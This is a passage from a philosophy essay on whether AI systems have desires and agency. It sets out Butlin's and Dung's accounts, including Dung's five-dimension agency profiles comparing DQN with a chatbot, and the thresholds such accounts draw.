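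Smithies and Weiss explain the case differently. They point out that Radioman is not disposed to feel attracted to turning on radios, and they argue that desires give us reasons only because they dispose us to have such feelings. If so, a system that felt nothing could meet both of Butlin's conditions and still lack desires that give it reasons. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, instead defends the view that a desire is basically a disposition to bring something about. On that view, we can say that Radioman wants the radios on, however pointless the desire is.

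Butlin returns to the dispute in a later chapter, *Desire in AI*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, many AI systems arguably pursue goals, and the learning methods used to train many of them resemble those associated with human and animal desires. The abstract says the chapter will present arguments on both sides, but it doesn't state a conclusion. Butlin also thinks that cases from AI can help us test proposed conditions for desire, so the 2024 conditions could change. Butlin is more settled on the claim that a system can have goals and be an agent whether or not it has desires.

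Radioman's case supports that separation. When he walks across the room and turns the knob, he is surely acting, in a way that someone who sneezes is not. If he does this without a desire to turn on the radio, the belief-desire account of action is wrong. If he does have that desire, then desire requires so little that Isabella may have one too. Either way, his case gives us no reason to say that language agents can't act.

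The stricter notion of desire may still matter for other questions, such as welfare. As *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains, many philosophers distinguish genuine desires from compulsions because they doubt that satisfying a compulsion makes anyone's life go better. A system could be an agent without having any desires whose satisfaction would make its life go better.

### Agency in five dimensions

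Dung thinks each of the rival accounts captures part of agency, and that we learn more by giving every system a profile. DQN and a chatbot without tools would have roughly these profiles.

| Dimension | What it covers | DQN | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations and, at a higher level, choosing by the value of expected outcomes | Minimal, since it acts on learned values of moves | Minimal |
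| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt and, at a higher level, relying on what it has learned | Fairly high | None, since it waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Low, since its world is virtual | None, since a person has to act on its text |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value, over longer or shorter periods | Some | Limited, especially beyond one conversation |
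| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on reasons and revise them | None | Unclear |

The last dimension, acting for reasons, is deliberately demanding. Butlin argues that systems such as R-Max act for reasons because they choose by predicting results, but Dung counts that ability as a high level of goal-directedness. For Dung, reasons must be mental states that belong to the system, and one way a system can make them its own is by being able to reflect on them and endorse or reject them. A chatbot can write a paragraph that weighs its reasons, but we would need to know whether that paragraph affects what it does.

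Software can change a chatbot's profile without changing the model. Tools let it edit files or send messages, which raises its efficacy. A timer that prompts it every morning would seem to give it some autonomy, though we would hardly say that the timer had made it more of an agent. Efficacy is also a doubtful guide to whether something is an agent at all. Dung accepts that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lacks efficacy but is still an agent.

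On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so some pairs of systems can't be ranked. DQN scores higher than the chatbot on autonomy and efficacy, but if the chatbot has any intentionality at all, neither has more agency overall. Leaving such pairs unranked seems better than inventing a total score, which would require us to decide how much efficacy is worth a given amount of reflection.

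Although Dung's account is graded, it has at least two thresholds. The first is minimal goal-directedness, which a system needs to be an agent at all. The second is the start of the planning dimension, where Dung follows Butlin in requiring that sensitivity to instrumental value be learned. On this definition, a chess program that never learned anything does not score on planning, even if it searches many moves ahead.

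Dung's account therefore keeps the instrumental view as the minimum for planning. We could accept the whole profile and still use Butlin's threshold to decide which systems to call agents. The dispute is over whether to draw that line at planning or, as Dung does, at minimal goal-directedness.

All living things meet Dung's lower threshold for agency, including bacteria and cuckoo chicks. That is an advantage for anyone who thinks instinctive behaviour can be action. But chess programs that never learned also meet it, and perhaps pretrained models do too, since Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex pretrained model is to suppose that its goal is to predict text accurately. The 60/40 example counts against attributing that goal to pretrained models.

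The thermostat is also a problem for the lower threshold. Dung excludes pocket calculators because they don't continuously seek or maintain any state. But a thermostat maintains a temperature, even when windows are open or nights are cold. Dung could exclude it on the ground that a simple rule predicts its behaviour just as well. But a short rule may also predict much of what a bacterium does, and Dung wants to count the bacterium as an agent.
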